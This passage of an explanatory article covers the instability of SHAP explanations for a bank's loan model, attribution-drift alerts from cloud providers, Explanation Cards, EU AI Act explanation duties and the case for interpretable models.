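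The test can still mislead. If a code for the handling office also identifies the careless broker, changing only the channel will understate the model's reliance on that broker, so the team should change both. Some altered applications may also be impossible in practice, such as one that lists "branch" as the channel for a loan product only brokers sell, and the team can learn little from the model's predictions for those.

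Retraining without the column also tests whether the model can do its job without that feature. The team needs to retrain several times with the column and several times without it, because retraining alone can change both accuracy and attributions. The choice of test data matters even more. Accuracy on the old loans will probably fall without the channel column, because that broker's customers did default more often, and the repair will look like a mistake. The bank should test on applications received since it dropped the broker. Until enough of those loans have been repaid or have defaulted, old loans from other brokers are a reasonable substitute.

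### Adapting the steps to debugging and case review

A developer searching for faults should explain many cases with separate seeds and use a low threshold, because they can dismiss a false alarm with one query. They should switch to shared seeds when comparing a model before and after a repair. A low threshold is also safer when annotators' corrections go back into training, because missing a spurious feature seems to do more harm than correcting one the model doesn't use.

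Case review calls for more caution about what goes on the list, because a wrong reason may reach the applicant. The bank could run the explainer ten times when it makes the decision, save the combined result, and use that version for the officer's screen, the letter and any appeal. Ten separate lists would probably make the officer doubt a sound prediction. One summary would be enough:

| Reason | Average attribution | Runs in the top three |
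|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.17 | 10 of 10 |
| Debt share, income, years in job, broker channel | 0.04 to 0.05 each | 4 to 6 of 10 each |

The letter could then give missed payments as the main reason and say that several other factors contributed about equally.

The bank should also check for problems it already knows about. Its staff know about the careless broker, so the software can show the channel's attribution for every broker applicant, even when it isn't among the top three. A short watch list of such features would help the officer more than a longer explanation would. Even a single query with the channel changed would be enough to show whether the channel affects the model's output.

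Ten runs per case may be too expensive for a large model, so a team may have to save them for refusals, appeals and overrides.

### What do attribution-drift alerts measure?

Several cloud providers offer alerts for *attribution drift*, a change in how much features contribute to a deployed model's predictions. Google Cloud recommends monitoring attributions because true outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and attributions can change before then. A bank, for example, may wait months to find out whether its new loans were good.

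AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a service that ranks the features by their combined attributions in the training data and again in live data. (AWS closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.) The service compares the two rankings with a score called NDCG, for normalised discounted cumulative gain:

NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

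Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in the live data, and a is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed. In the AWS example, a college's admissions model relied mostly on test scores (0.70), then grades (0.50), then class rank (0.05), and the live data reverse that order. The score is 0.715 / 1.040, or 0.69, which triggers an alert because it is below 0.90.

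Small swaps in the ranking barely lower this score. Suppose run A's attributions for the refused applicant were the bank's averages for its training data, with the 14 minor features sharing their 0.03 equally, and the live data gave run B's order. The NDCG would be 0.98, so there would be no alert even though two of the top three features had changed. That is the right outcome if the change is only noise. But if a real change moved the broker channel from third place to last, the score would be 0.97, which also wouldn't trigger an alert. Because missed payments dominate the score, no sensible threshold can separate these two events.

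The bank would do better to watch the broker channel itself. According to *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, AWS also publishes a combined SHAP value for each feature, and a team can set its own alarm on that value. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes alerts with a separate threshold for each feature, 0.3 by default. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* uses NDCG, as AWS does, but lets users set the threshold. Its attribution alerts are still in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production.

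None of these three guides explains how to measure explainer noise before choosing a threshold. Microsoft's comes closest. It advises involving data scientists who know the model, to avoid sending so many alerts that the team stops reading them.

### How far above the noise should a threshold be?

An alert threshold within the range of the noise produces meaningless alerts, because rerunning the explainer on the same data could trigger them. Suppose the bank monitors 20 features once a day, and the noise in each day's change follows a bell curve. A threshold of two standard deviations would produce about 0.9 false alerts a day, three would produce about one every 18 days, and four about one every two years. However, a real change exactly as large as the threshold triggers an alert on only half of the days, though a lasting change will probably trigger one within a few days.

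Monitoring averages many explanations, which can greatly reduce the noise. If each attribution has an independent standard error of 0.02, the average over 400 applicants has a standard error of 0.001, and the difference between two such daily averages has a standard error of 0.0014. An example in Google Cloud's documentation uses attribution thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02. If those are in the same units, even the lower threshold would be about seven times the standard error of the difference.

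But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all 400 explanations share. If the monitor draws new background rows each day, and they shift every applicant's attribution by the same random amount, typically about 0.01, almost half of the comparisons would exceed the 0.01 threshold by chance. Keeping the background rows fixed removes this source of false alerts.

Changing the number of samples can also look like drift. One of the AWS service's options averages the absolute values of the attributions, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. A feature the model never uses, with errors of 0.02, gets an average of about 0.016 however many applicants the bank includes. If somebody cuts the number of samples to a quarter, the average doubles to 0.032. The AWS example uses 100 samples, which is plenty for three features with eight possible subsets, but a team that used 100 samples for the bank's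 20 features would get much noisier values.

Applicants also vary from week to week. That variation isn't explainer noise, but it can trigger alerts too, so the bank should compare some ordinary weeks with each other before it sets the threshold. When an alert does arrive, three reruns can narrow down the cause:

- Explain the same live cases again with a new seed. If the change disappears, it was probably noise.
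- Explain the old cases with the current model. If their attributions have changed by more than the noise floor, the model is at least part of the cause.
- Explain the live cases with the old model. If the change is still there, it comes from the inputs, for example from a new data source or a different mix of applicants.

Google Cloud also suggests adding up the attributions of related features, such as all those describing the type of loan. This works well for the bank's overlapping columns. Debt share and income swapped places between runs A and B, but their attributions added up to 0.10 both times.

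### What would an Explanation Card add?

A noise floor shows how repeatable an attribution is, but not what readers can conclude from it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that providers attach the results of extra tests and plain instructions for reading each explanation, so that readers don't have to work out its limits themselves.

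SHAP values from other patients don't establish how one patient's predicted risk would change with age. In one paper's main SHAP example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease for a 43-year-old patient, whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. A plot of other patients shows values near zero at age 53, so the doctor may conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. For one patient in the paper, the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but raising the patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. This can happen because changing age may also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

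The card shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients and a curve that estimates how age affects the prediction. To check how far the doctor can trust the curve, the software changes each patient's age, records how the prediction changes, and draws dotted lines around the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve roughly as the effect of age. If they are far apart, the card displays a warning against doing so.

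The dotted lines come from direct queries to the model, so they contain no explainer noise. The SHAP values may still contain some, so a team that uses KernelSHAP should add its rerun results to the card.

Günther and colleagues also prove that the curves for all the features together describe the model well if each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature. If each of d features leaves a variance of at most ε unexplained in its own SHAP value, the sum of the curves reproduces the model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. This bound is loose for a table like the bank's. With 20 features and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.01 each, it allows a typical error of up to 0.2, which is useless for a default probability. The real error may be much smaller, so the measured lines are more informative than the theorem.

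Another card in the paper is closer to the bank's refusal letter. It tells a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old), but says this advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also says that other changes, such as a new job, could alter the decision. With these conditions stated, an applicant could plan around the advice.

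The researchers haven't yet tested the cards on users. The SHAP card is fairly technical, and uncertainty ranges didn't improve people's decisions in an earlier experiment, so the cards may not improve them either.

### What does the EU AI Act require?

Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output properly, and a card contains that kind of information. The bank could also use the card to explain a decision to an applicant under Article 86. The argument is plausible, but the technical standards that will guide compliance are still in development, and the Act doesn't mention explanation cards.

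The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system too much. It doesn't require explanations to be the same on every run, but an officer who doesn't know that the third reason on a list is nearly a matter of chance can hardly interpret the list correctly.

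A warning about automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where it's used cause the bias.

The bank's model would probably count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act covers assessing people's creditworthiness. Having a loan officer review the refusals wouldn't change that. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

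In July 2026, an amending law published on EUR-Lex postponed Article 14 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not move the Act's general application date (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on most Annex III systems that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

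Its force before December 2027 is less clear, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed. If a high-risk system was already in use before the new date, the Act applies to its operator only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities have a separate deadline. The bank could argue on either ground that its present model isn't covered yet. It may still owe applicants an explanation under data-protection law, which has its own rules for fully automated decisions.

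*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A reason that changes when a bank reruns its software would fail that test, because an applicant who disproved it might be given another.

### Would it be better to drop surrogate explanations?

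The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read directly, rather than opaque models with explanations attached. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) summarises her argument that surrogate models used as explanations only approximate the original model and can misrepresent its reasoning, while readable models can perform about as well as opaque ones when the data have meaningful features. It also cites a comparison of models that predict reoffending, in which the readable ones were just as accurate.

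*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gives this argument some direct support. It compared KernelSHAP and LIME rankings with a model's known feature importances, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten shared only about six features with the true top ten. Some of that gap may arise because LIME measures something slightly different from the model's own importances, but users would presumably want the model's own importances.

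A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares an opaque model with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up one readable curve per feature. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7 percent of the time, and the additive model scored 0.900. A predictor built from SHAP explanations of the opaque model scored 0.895. The researchers conclude that a team can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown.

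That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the SHAP-based predictor was no better than the readable model. Whatever made the opaque model more accurate was therefore largely missing from the explanations. A bank that chose the opaque model would gain 0.017 in AUC from behaviour that its explanations don't convey. Whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much money the extra accuracy saves and how much harm a hidden fault could do.

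The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model also varies between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network for tabular data. The network was as accurate as the opaque models, including XGBoost, on two datasets and slightly less accurate than XGBoost on three others. The bank can measure the difference on its own data in an afternoon, and should do so before it invests in stabilising explanations.

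A readable model has no explainer noise, because its reasons are part of the calculation. The developer could look up exactly how many points the broker channel adds to the risk score and would get the same answer every time. The model can still switch between relying on income and relying on debt share when the bank retrains it. People can also overlook its faults, as some of the data scientists in the earlier income-model experiment did.

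Direct tests are the other alternative, and they work on any model, but somebody has to think of the test first. Nobody would change the application channel for thousands of past applicants without some reason to suspect it, and a surrogate explanation can provide that reason even if it lists the channel in only four runs out of ten. If a team can't replace its model, perhaps because it bought the model from a vendor, its best option is probably to use explanations to identify suspicious features and direct tests to check them.
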